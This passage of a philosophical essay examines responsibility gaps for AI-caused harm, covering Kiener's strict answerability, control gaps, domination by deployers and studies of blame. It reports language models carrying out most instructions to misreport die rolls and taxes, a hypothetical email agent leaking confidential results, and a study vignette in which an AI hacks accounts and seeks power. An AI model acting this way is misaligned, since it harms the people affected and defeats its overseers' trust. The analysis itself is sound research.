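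Kiener defends his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do what you have a reason to do, Gardner argued, the reason "does not evaporate", even if you were justified in not doing it or it is now too late. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way or at least apologise. Kiener thinks something similar is true of the driver's obligation to prevent accidents. He works out the next best thing by asking what the driver must not do. A driver who dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be callous, and his disrespect would harm the parents again. Answering to them is a large part of how he avoids this.

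The argument is weakest where it goes from the beach example to the lorry driver. Gardner was writing about reasons that people fail to act on, but Kiener accepts that the driver did everything his obligation required. Kiener instead locates the failure in the difference between what the driver's precautions were for and what happened. It might be simpler to say that the driver had a reason not to kill the child and did not satisfy it. Gardner's principle would then apply directly. But it would also apply to anyone who harms another person, and Kiener wants to limit answerability to people with an obligation to guard against the particular kind of harm.

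The appeal to callousness works better. The parents can demand more from the driver than the ordinary decency a passer-by should show, though a critic could say that is all he owes. They can demand to know how he was driving, and Kiener's theory explains why. He presents it as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument, which seems about right. His *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) turns the lorry case into a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. It also replies to the objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. Kiener (2025), a book on AI, centres on strict answerability.

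### From the lorry driver to the driverless lorry

Now suppose that an AI system drives the lorry. Many people helped to put it on the road, including engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user. Kiener explores the causation clause with two blameless characters, Carol, who develops a self-driving vehicle's software, and Dan, who owns or operates it. The vehicle crashes in each version of the story.

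In the first version, Carol's software and Dan's settings both make the vehicle accelerate, and either alone would have caused the crash. Kiener compares them to two assassins whose bullets hit the same victim at the same moment. In the second version, a glitch in Dan's settings causes the crash, but a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise. In the third, Carol's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. Neither would have caused the crash without the other.

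| | Who is answerable, according to Kiener | Who could have prevented the crash by changing only their own part |
|---|---|---|
| **Either cause is enough** | Carol and Dan | Neither |
| **Dan's settings, with Carol's system as backup** | Dan | Neither |
| **Both causes are necessary** | Carol and Dan | Either |

Kiener does not give the last column himself, but it follows from his descriptions. It counts only changes to the software, the settings and the tyres, and leaves out other options, such as Dan leaving the vehicle in the garage. In the second case, Carol and Dan have equally little power over the crash, but only Dan has to answer for it, because his settings caused it and her backup system did not. Answerability of this kind depends on what actually caused the harm, whereas the power to prevent it depends on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

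Carol is no less answerable if Dan is answerable too. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in rejecting the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for another. A person is either answerable or not. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to answer, or it may be reasonable to approach somebody else first, but they still have the obligation.

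The obligation clause then determines which contributors count. Kiener assumes everyone who develops or uses an AI system has an obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it, and many people have further obligations because of their jobs. Testers must try unusual scenarios, for example, and users must stay alert. This is a generous assumption, but the clause still excludes some people. Millions of people wrote the texts that developers use to train language models, and in a sense they contribute to the models' output. They had no obligation to guard against bad medical advice from a system they had never heard of, so the two clauses do not make them answerable for it.

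Even so, many people remain answerable. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that this abundance is itself a problem. We can't hold hundreds of people answerable for one crash, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

This does not show that anyone is to blame, and *Responsibility Gaps* notes that people can have an explanation for a harm and still lack redress. Kiener replies that a gap exists only when something we need is missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call this a responsibility gap, because we don't expect anyone to be. He argues that once people have a fair system for making each other answer, it is unclear why they would also need to blame anyone, unless the answers revealed a fault. This is the least convincing part of his case, because a bereaved family may get a full and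 honest account from everyone involved and still want someone to pay for the funeral.

### Answering for an AI agent

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply a newer version of the theory to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They describe a woman who leads a research group and has an agent handle her correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she checked every message, but would miss a lot of what matters to her if she looked only at overall patterns. They propose that she do most of her overseeing beforehand, by writing down rules, values, limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she would read the logs and revise the rules.

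If something then goes wrong, she is answerable whether or not she was at fault. Baum and colleagues base this on her "prior opportunity for precaution". This seems different from the two clauses of 2024, which mention only causing a harm and having had an obligation to guard against it. Perhaps the difference is small, since it would be odd to oblige someone to take precautions that she had no chance to take. But it means that strict answerability depends on control more than it first appears to. Even the driver who did not control the collision had the chance to check his brakes.

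A chance to take precautions is much less than the ability to prevent the harm. Good brakes won't always stop a lorry in time when a child runs into the road. The researcher can write excellent rules and still find that her agent has insulted a colleague in a way that none of them would have prohibited. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the objection that this kind of oversight could give people an illusion of control.

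### Taking responsibility by declaration

Before arguing that there is no responsibility gap, Kiener asked whether people could close one at will. A patient makes an operation permissible just by consenting to it. Perhaps someone could similarly make herself responsible for what a machine did by declaring that she is.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had already proposed something like this for autonomous weapons. Before any fighting, a military commander would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons might do. Kiener thought this could not work. If the commander is not at fault, her declaration does not make it proper for others to blame her, just as declaring that she deserves hatred would not make her hateful. If she is at fault, others can blame her without the declaration. He concluded that people can take on answerability but not blame.

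Kiener's argument relied on a comparison with promises. A promise gives its recipient some authority, because she can insist on it or release the other person from it. According to the philosopher David Owens, people can make binding promises because it is good for us to have such authority. Kiener thought that victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can demand or waive, rather than having to hope that someone will be kind enough to give one. Only people who helped to develop or use the system can satisfy this interest, since an explanation from a stranger would be useless or even insulting. Because such people are mostly free to say nothing, he accepted that the gap might only narrow rather than close.

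Under strict answerability, Carol, Dan and everyone else were answerable from the start. Kiener therefore no longer has to claim that someone can create responsibility where there was none, which was the obvious worry. By stepping forward, a volunteer allows the victims to turn to her in particular without treating her unjustly, which helps with the problem of abundance.

The possibility of taking responsibility afterwards is also a problem for the symmetry claim. Imagine two identical crashes. After the first, an engineer makes herself answerable by declaring that she takes responsibility. After the second, another engineer in the same position stays silent, and no one else is answerable either. The two cases differ only after the crash, so if the first engineer could have prevented her crash, the second could have too. In that case, no one answers for the second crash even though someone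 could have prevented it. A defender of the claim would have to say that anyone with that much power was answerable all along, which makes the declaration unnecessary.

Several other writers also weaken the link between responsibility and control. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions Goetze, who thinks people can bear vicarious responsibility for a system with which they are morally entangled. Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) that an old dispute underlies such proposals. On one view, a person must *be* responsible, usually because she had abilities such as control, before others may hold her responsible. On the other, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", our practices of resenting and blaming each other come first and determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon classified seven authors on AI and responsibility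 and found none who started from our practices and also believed in responsibility gaps.

If responsibility depends on our practices, we can adapt those practices to new machines. But holding people responsible for a machine doesn't give them the ability to stop it, although it may give them a reason to install an off switch.

### Looking for blame earlier

The other way of denying the gap keeps the control condition. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that some of the harms machines cause are blameless, and that blame for the rest is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that people who think they have found a gap tend to miss these two points.

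The *no-blame point* is that something bad can happen, or someone can even do wrong, without anybody deserving blame. The man who broke his promise to help a friend move house had a justification. Someone who acts under coercion, or out of ignorance that is not her own fault, has an excuse. Young children are exempt from blame because they can't yet respond properly to moral reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that today's machines resemble young children in this respect. They object to Sparrow's remark that a human soldier who did what a killer robot did would face a war crimes charge, because it compares the robot with an adult. They call this comparison the *anthropomorphic mistake*. If the robot is more like a young child, we should not be surprised that we can't blame it.

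When a toddler does serious damage, though, people ask where the parents were. The *indirect-blame point* is that someone may be to blame for an earlier act or omission, even if someone else did the damage. If you sabotage a car and its owner crashes, you may be indirectly to blame for the crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible. In one of their examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, a machine breaks down, and a worker is injured. The enablers are to blame, while the operators running the plant that day have an excuse because safety measures were not their job. A fully self-driving car has no operators, so it is even easier to overlook the negligent engineer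 who worked on it years ago and miles away.

They make the same point in response to the fear that companies will use their machines to escape blame. Anyone who sets up a machine to do something wrong for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

This narrows the disagreement with Matthias but doesn't settle it. If the elevator's manufacturer was careless, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would blame the manufacturer, and Matthias need not object. If everybody took proper care, both sides agree that nobody is to blame for the executive's long wait. Matthias says this leaves a responsibility gap, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that it was an accident and that no responsibility is missing.

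Gong (2025) also traces responsibility to earlier actions, but sets weaker conditions. Where no one seems responsible for a harm, he would assign responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control", meaning that they did something that led to the present lack of control, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong maintains that in theory every apparent gap involves at least one such person. This seems too strong, since a charity might install Matthias's cancer-diagnosis machine in a poor rural district without anyone there expecting to gain by it. Someone could also meet both conditions without having done anything wrong, so they would fit a rule about who should pay better than a theory of who deserves blame.

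Oimann and Tollon describe a related argument by Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because she controls the risk of harm, even if she does not control the harm itself.

### Whether a responsibility gap is a contradiction

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also have a more ambitious argument. They claim that responsibility gaps cannot exist, because the idea contradicts itself. The argument goes like this:

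1. Suppose that a machine did something for which blame is fitting.
2. Suppose also that no human can be blamed for it. (Together, 1 and 2 are their definition of a responsibility gap.)
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
4. If there is a reason to attribute it, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

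Strictly, step 6 needs one more premise. Step 5 is that the blame can be attributed, not that it must go to a human. If the machine could bear the blame, 1 and 2 could both be true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would accept this, because they think a company may be able to bear blame that none of its members deserves, but they assume today's machines can't bear blame.

The crucial step, step 4, applies a principle that the philosopher Bart Streumer has defended, "reason implies can", on which there is a reason for someone to do something only if she can do it. The principle is attractive. It would be wonderful if someone went back in time and stopped the Black Death, but nobody alive today has a reason to do it.

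One can accept both Streumer's principle and Gardner's view that a reason survives after it has become too late to act on it. Gardner thinks it survives as a reason to do the next best thing, and the parent who missed the day at the beach can still do that. Someone who believes in gaps might use Gardner's view to argue that when there is nobody to blame, the reason to blame turns into a reason to explain or compensate. But the parent could have gone to the beach that morning, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody could ever have fairly blamed anyone.

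A better reply concerns the word "can". In one sense, people can always blame the engineer, and they often do, but in a gap they can't blame her *fairly*. So premise 3 has to mean that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone fairly. A believer in gaps can reject this. She may think that a person who deserves the blame is missing, and her complaint is that the world would be more just if there were one. "Reason implies can" limits what we have reason to do, but we may still reasonably regret what we can't change. A widow, for example, can wish that someone were to blame for her husband's death without having a reason to blame anybody.

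Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that blame cannot be fitting in the abstract. Oimann and Tollon explain that an emotion is fitting when there is a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to feel it *towards* someone or something. If resentment is fitting, there must be someone it is fitting to resent. This is a good point, and it makes the contradiction obvious without Streumer's principle. But it also shows how much the argument depends on the word "fitting" in their definition. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a mismatch between strong intuitions and theories, which can differ without contradiction. The wide definition, which concerns only whether holding someone responsible would be unfair, doesn't mention fitting blame either. The argument therefore refutes only one definition of a responsibility gap.

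Veluwenkamp has since proposed a replacement. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* describes an "epistemic responsibility gap" as a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. The idea is useful because investigators may fail to find the negligent engineer even though she exists. But such a gap does not indicate a power gap, because the engineer could have prevented the harm whether or not anyone finds her.

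### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is the control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control falls short of the *moral* control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine need not have this ability, but if it affects people, it should behave in some ways as though it did.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to decide how much control an agent should have. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who has an accident with the sun in her eyes has no such gap, though her accident may be just as terrible, because we accept that level of risk when we let people drive. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke had objected that a machine would become acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than humans do. Veluwenkamp and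 Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be stricter, since we forgive some flaws in people, as part of being human, that we would not forgive in a machine.

From this they derive a *duty of moral control*, which is a duty to avoid control gaps or to close them. A moral agent has this duty regarding herself, so the drunk driver should have made sure that he was fit to drive. For machines, the duty falls on the enablers. They can fulfil it in four ways:

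- turning the machine into a genuine moral agent, which is not a realistic option today
- designing it so that human operators understand it and can step in effectively
- adding safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage
- restricting where and how people may use it, as when drones have to keep away from built-up areas

The first two increase the moral control that the machine has or imitates, and the last two reduce the amount it needs. The enablers are to blame for leaving a control gap open even if it never causes harm.

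A machine has a control gap when it falls short of the standard it ought to meet, whether or not humans have power over it. The inconsiderate elevator had a control gap even though the caretaker beside it could stop it at any time. A space probe that meets every reasonable standard of safety has no control gap, even if nobody on Earth can intervene once it has started its descent.

A control gap usually suggests that people did have power. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a machine's control gap exists because its enablers failed in their duty. It would make little sense to speak of a duty to close the gap if nobody could have built the machine better, restricted it or kept it out of use.

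### How often the symmetry claim applies

If Kiener is right, somebody is answerable for nearly every harm caused by an AI system. The symmetry claim about answerability would then have hardly any cases to apply to, and it could be true for that reason alone. We also can't reverse the claim and infer that someone was in control because people are answerable. The lorry driver, for example, is answerable even though his only answer is that he wasn't in control.

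A few harms may fall outside Kiener's two clauses, and they cast some doubt on the symmetry claim. The early cigarette companies presumably had no obligation to guard against a danger that nobody suspected, so the obligation clause does not make them answerable for the deaths. Kiener offers the clauses only as a sufficient condition, so the companies might be answerable for some other reason. If they aren't, nobody has to answer for the deaths, even though the companies could have stopped selling cigarettes.

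For blame, the result depends on how responsibility gaps are defined. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any gaps in their sense, so for them the symmetry claim again has no cases to apply to. On the wide definition, their blameless accidents count as gaps when an AI system causes them. Careful people could have prevented some of these accidents by keeping the system off the market. The symmetry claim holds only if there are no such cases, and the two points about blame give no reason to expect that.

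To know whether people lacked control, we have to examine what they could have done. Suppose that the research leader's agent sends unpublished results to a journalist. Baum and colleagues list four kinds of failure that could explain this. She may never have told the agent that the results were confidential (specification), or the system may have turned her instruction into a rule that did not cover journalists (translation). The rule may have been fine but the agent broke it (compliance), or the logs may have shown similar leaks for weeks and she never read them (inspection). She could have prevented the first failure by adding a sentence to her instructions, and the last by spending half an hour reading the logs. In the other two cases, she may have had no way to prevent the leak except not using the agent, while its developer might have been able to do a great deal. She is answerable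 in all four cases, so knowing that she is answerable doesn't tell us which failure occurred.

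## The case that someone holds power where no one is held responsible

Many of the people in the examples so far were unlucky, ignorant or careless. Some critics of AI worry instead that companies and agencies have a lot of power over the people their systems affect, and that responsibility gaps protect this power because nobody has to answer for how it is used. If they are right, the symmetry claim fails where it matters most, because anyone who relied on it would conclude that nobody had power when a company or agency had too much of it.

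### Maas on domination

*Machine learning and power relations* (Maas, 2022) develops this worry into an argument based on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. On his account, you are dominated if someone has power over you that is both superior to yours and unaccountable, even if they never use it. A kind dictator who leaves the citizens alone still dominates them, because he could change his mind and they couldn't stop him. A democratic government also has power over its citizens, but they can contest its decisions, and the separation of powers keeps it in check.

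Maas's main example is a bank that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. The system compares each new application with earlier ones that succeeded or failed. For Maas, the developers are all the people who shape the system before its release, including managers, programmers and outside experts. The bank is the deployer (Maas says "user"), and the applicants are the people the system affects.

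Her argument has six steps:

1. Developers and deployers influence how the system behaves, and the system affects other people.
2. So those people depend on the developers and deployers to get what they need.
3. If one person depends on another for something, the other has power over her.
4. The system is opaque and learns from data, so it is often unclear who should answer for its decisions, and on what grounds.
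5. So developers and deployers have superior power over the people affected, and this power is to some extent unaccountable.
6. Superior and unaccountable power is domination, so there is at least a potential for domination.

Step 3 comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who analyses power in terms of what people need from each other. Suppose an applicant wants a loan. She can't approve it herself, but the bank can, so she depends on the bank to act, and the bank has the power to decide whether she gets the loan. For Castelfranchi, such dependence and power always go together.

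As an example of step 4, suppose most past applicants from a certain postcode did not get loans. The system may learn to reject new applicants from that postcode, judging them on other people's applications. If the bank then trains the system on these rejections, the pattern gets stronger. An applicant who suspects that her address counted against her may be unable to find out, and may not know whom to ask. Maas doesn't think judging people by statistics is always wrong. On Pettit's view, it might be acceptable as long as applicants could effectively hold the right person to account.

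Maas claims only a potential for domination, and she thinks domination comes in degrees. The bank dominates an applicant less if the applicant can go to another bank, if she wants spare cash rather than a home for her family, or if the bank makes one person responsible for everything the system does. Maas accepts that any single programmer's influence may be negligible, and attributes the power to all the developers and deployers together. She adds in a footnote that they have this power only through the system, which makes her claim weaker than it first seems.

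### Unaccountable power and responsibility gaps

The dictator is unaccountable because nobody can make him answer for what he does. But he is still responsible for it, and it would be fair to blame him. A responsibility gap exists only if it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. So a bank that hides its lending criteria and ignores complaints may well dominate its customers without any responsibility gap. Its power is still a serious problem, but the symmetry claim doesn't apply to it.

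To argue that there is a real responsibility gap, Maas relies on Matthias, whom she cites along with Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. They claim that learning weakens the causal link between a system's design and its behaviour, so that no individual can reasonably answer for what the system does. But Matthias reached this conclusion by arguing that nobody had enough control over the system. Maas therefore seems to need developers to have too little control to be responsible but enough to dominate people.

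The difficulty already affects step 2. On Castelfranchi's account, you depend on someone for something only if they can provide it. If the developers can't make the system treat every applicant fairly, an applicant who needs fair treatment doesn't depend on them for it. This is easy to miss in the loan example, because a bank can always approve a loan by hand, but it is more obvious with Matthias's elevator. The executive on the 34th floor needed an elevator within a few minutes. If Matthias is right, the manufacturer couldn't have guaranteed him one, so it didn't have this kind of power over him, although the caretaker with the switch did.

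### Two kinds of control

Control over a particular decision is different from control over the arrangement that produces the decisions. The bank doesn't choose which applicants the system will reject, and may be unable to predict it. But it chose to use the system, and it can decide which past loans the system learns from, whether a clerk reviews the rejections, and when to switch the system off. Maas's developers include the people who decide what error rate is acceptable, which is also a choice about the arrangement. So if the gap Matthias describes concerns particular decisions and the power Maas describes concerns the arrangement, Maas can consistently accept both.

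However, the more evidence Maas gives that the bank has power, the harder it is to believe that nobody at the bank is responsible. If the bank knew that the arrangement would wrongly reject some people and chose it anyway, it seems responsible for at least that choice. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, similarly argues that companies that deploy AI usually have decisive control over a system's goals, guardrails, and monitoring, and over how staff escalate problems. The post gives this control as a reason to doubt that there are responsibility gaps here, even when the work is split among many parties.

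There may still be a gap in blame. Suppose the bank took every reasonable precaution and the system still wrongly rejected a woman, because of a quirk that no available test would have revealed. Perhaps no one is to blame for her rejection. But there is no power gap, because the bank could have asked a clerk to read her application. If no one is to blame, this is a counterexample to the symmetry claim about blame, like the case of the caretaker who had no idea that anyone was stuck. The claim about answerability is unaffected, because the bank still owes her an account of why it let a machine decide.

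Whether the bank also dominates her depends largely on how it responds when she complains. If someone reviews her application and can reverse the decision, the bank is answering for its power. If the bank tells her that the computer decided and nobody can say why, it is applying a good excuse too broadly. It may be true that nobody chose to reject *her*, but somebody chose to have no appeals, and the system's unpredictability doesn't excuse that choice. Lukes had a similar complaint about officials who blame the constraints they work under. This seems to be the best argument that a responsibility gap can shield power, because people accept a true excuse for one decision as if it covered the whole arrangement.

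Maas thinks it unrealistic to give everyone equal power over AI systems, since most people have neither the skills nor the wish to develop them. She would instead make the people who hold that power accountable for it. She proposes that outsiders audit the systems, because companies can't always be trusted to check themselves. She would also invite the people affected to object while developers are still designing the system, when it is easier to identify a questionable decision and the person who made it. Both measures would be pointless if developers and deployers had no control over the arrangement. Maas also welcomes legal liability, which would let applicants force somebody to answer, but she doesn't think it is enough, because the person who is legally liable may not be the one who is morally accountable.

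### The loophole argument

Pettit had a related worry about companies, long before today's AI agents. The members of a company are often "blamelessly ignorant" of how their contributions affect what it does. Suppose the company did something terrible and none of them was to blame. If it made no sense to blame the company either, Pettit argued, people would have a perverse incentive to form a company to do something bad and self-serving, and to arrange its affairs so that each of them had an excuse. He concluded that we should hold companies themselves responsible.

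The same worry arises for machines, except that few people think we can blame a machine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote a 2019 study, written for the Council of Europe, that warned that technology companies could benefit from AI without bearing its burdens. According to the study, social media companies had already achieved the "naked exercise of power without responsibility".

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that Pettit's argument rests on a confusion. People who form a company to do harm and get away with it are responsible for forming it and for trying to deceive everybody else about their part in the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's point about indirect blame extends this reply to machines, so in their view the loophole doesn't exist. They add that they don't deny that power can be abused.

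The reply works well against schemers, but a company can benefit from a responsibility gap without scheming. One lender might buy an opaque system because it wants to turn away people from poor districts without having to admit it. This lender is clearly to blame. Another lender might buy the same system because it is cheap. After about a year, its managers notice that complaints about the system never lead to anything, and they find this convenient. They did not set anything up to escape blame, though we may still blame them for failing to look into the complaints. That is a different charge, and it depends on what they should have known.

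In practice, even the first lender, the schemer, may escape blame, because proving it is to blame requires showing what it was trying to do, and an opaque system helps to hide that. Bhargava and Velasquez's reply identifies who deserves blame but doesn't provide the evidence needed to blame them. This matters a great deal to the rejected applicants, but less for the symmetry claim, because a lender that deserves blame is responsible whether or not anyone can prove it.

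### Cheating through vague instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people take advantage of machines in this way. In most of them, participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

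In the first study, 597 people played the game under one of four conditions. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a simple program report for them, and how they instructed it depended on their condition.

| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number the die could show | about 75% |
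| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and among them the results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what people have to admit to themselves and others. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the program worked out the details, while someone who writes the rule "if the die shows a one, report a six" has spelled out the lie. But honesty also fell when people had to write rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

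The participants could deny that they had told the program to lie, but most of them probably knew what it would do. When Köbis and colleagues showed the three sets of training examples to a separate group and asked what the program would do after training on each, the most common answers were correct.

The dial is even more revealing. The program turned the dial's setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then changed randomly chosen reports until the reports added up to the target. A participant who set the dial in the middle couldn't choose which rolls the program would misreport, but she decided by how much it would misreport the total, and so how much money she would get. Like the bank, she had a lot of control over the arrangement but none over the particular decisions. Nobody would excuse her for not knowing which rolls the program would misreport.

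The figure of 15 per cent needs some care because only the last of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. Some people may also have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as an invitation to cheat. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported, and the result for the dial held up when they changed its labels. A more important limit is that participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating.

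The evidence is weaker for instructions in ordinary language, which is how people mostly instruct today's AI agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, roughly the same as with written rules. They did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a later version about tax, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. On average they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85 per cent, a real but small difference. How people give their instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether they give them to a machine.

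The difference in compliance was much bigger. The human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax version. A dishonest employer normally has to find an employee who will go along, and many won't. A compliant machine removes this obstacle and so gives the employer more power. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The most effective way to stop them from cheating was to add an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. Companies that deploy such models could add this ban, so they also have some power over the cheating.

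The participants knew roughly what they were asking for and got it, so they are to blame and there is no responsibility gap. But the experiments support a practical version of Pettit's worry. When people can get a dishonest result without spelling it out, many do, including people who would probably have been honest on their own. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction.

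### Whom people blame

A loophole of this kind is more useful if it fools other people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge a harm that involves a user and an AI system. Participants read a story in which the system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the system each caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

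In one of the five studies, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, she just tells it to make money, and hacking is the system's own idea. In the third, the system picks the goal as well: it starts to seek power after talking with the user and decides that it needs money. The average ratings were:

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system | Likelihood of the loss without the user |
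|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks it to hack | 87 | 47 | 24 |
| The user asks only for money | 50 | 74 | 41 |
| The system chooses its own goal | 49 | 73 | 48 |

When participants blamed the user less, they also thought she had made less of a difference. This seems to support the symmetry claim, but the ratings measure what people believe about blame and power, and people can be wrong about both. Two of the other studies suggest that people's judgments of blame do not closely track the user's power.

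In one experiment, 160 people read versions of a story in which the AI system had two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user did the same things as before. When she had asked only for money, her average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system, and her rating for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25. Describing the system as two parts doesn't change what the user could have done, so her power can't explain the drop. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the parts the story mentions, although nobody had told them that the ratings had to add up to a fixed total.

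The other study added the system's developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or never run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, with average ratings of around 80. They lowered their ratings of the user, especially when she had asked only for money, but hardly changed those of the AI system. Kiener would say that they were treating responsibility as a pie, but the developer's slice came out of the user's and not the AI system's. The result also counts against the idea that people stop blaming humans once a machine has acted on its own, since participants blamed both the AI system and the developer behind it.

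People also blamed an AI system less than a human for the same act. They gave a blame rating of 47 to an AI system that hacked accounts on a human's orders, and 87 to a human who did so on an AI system's orders. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see a machine as less free to refuse. They draw on the psychologist Mark Alicke, who held that people judge someone's control by whether she acted freely and on purpose, how directly her action caused the harm, and whether she wanted and expected the harm. The user who asks only for money acts freely, but she neither wants nor expects the hacking. People, like Matthias, therefore seem to count knowledge as part of control.

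The two sets of experiments leave open whether people can escape blame by being vague on purpose. People cheat more when they can keep their instructions vague, and observers blame a user less when her instructions leave the method open. But the user in Carro and Lagnado's story had an innocent aim and no reason to expect a crime, so it is reasonable to blame her less. The participants who turned the dial to profit had no such excuse. A proper test of the loophole argument would ask observers about someone who is deliberately vague and see whether they notice. Carro and Lagnado also used a single fictional crime and only British and American participants, and what people say about a story may differ from what they would do on a jury.

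Still, the drop from 50 to 28 should worry anyone who has to decide such cases. A company's lawyer might be able to describe the same AI product accurately as either one system or a dozen cooperating components. If jurors react as these participants did, the second description would make a user seem less responsible, even though she would have just as much power over the product.

### Credit for good outcomes

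Responsibility gaps can also arise when things go well. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation threatens meaningful work by creating "achievement gaps", in which people have less chance to achieve anything they deserve credit for. They judge an achievement by four things: the value of the result, whether the person brought it about by more than luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. A lottery winner bought the ticket, but becoming rich was not much of an achievement because it depended on luck.

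Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent for a website. Within an hour she has a good one, and she would have got a good one whatever style she had asked for. The website is valuable, she acted voluntarily, and luck had little to do with it. Only effort is missing, so she deserves little credit for the website. Yet she had complete power over whether to have one and considerable power over what it was like.

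In cases like the shopkeeper's, the less effort it takes to get what you want, the more power you have over it and the less credit you deserve for getting it. Abizadeh's mafia godfather is an extreme case. So someone may have controlled a good outcome even if no one deserves credit for it. Some achievement gaps do come with a lack of power. If the agent had produced a brilliant logo that the shopkeeper never asked for and couldn't get again, she would have deserved no credit for it and had little control over it.

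*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) finds that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis is ambiguous between a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that automation may cause achievement gaps to appear, and the shopkeeper's case requires only this version. Whether she really deserves so little credit is a separate question. If people merely fail to see what she contributed, she may deserve more credit than she gets, and her case shows only that credit is badly distributed.

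The shopkeeper example doesn't refute the symmetry claim, which is about harm. Blame doesn't depend on effort the way credit does. Philosophical Disquisitions (2023), Danaher's blog, summarizes a paper on this asymmetry. It suggests that society may be justified in holding people accountable for careless errors in text they generated with a language model, even if they put little skill or effort into it. The same lack of effort might mean that they deserve no credit for the good parts. If the shopkeeper's website gave customers dangerous advice that she never bothered to check, she couldn't defend herself by pointing out how little work she had done.

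Ordinary people seem to see it similarly. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues asked people in several countries about users who had produced helpful or harmful texts with a language model. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a helpful text if the model was personalised, meaning it had learned from her earlier writing. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame for harmful texts, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed a user more for a harmful text if she had used a language model, personalised or not, than if she had written it without one.

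## Whether power is counted for one person or for a group

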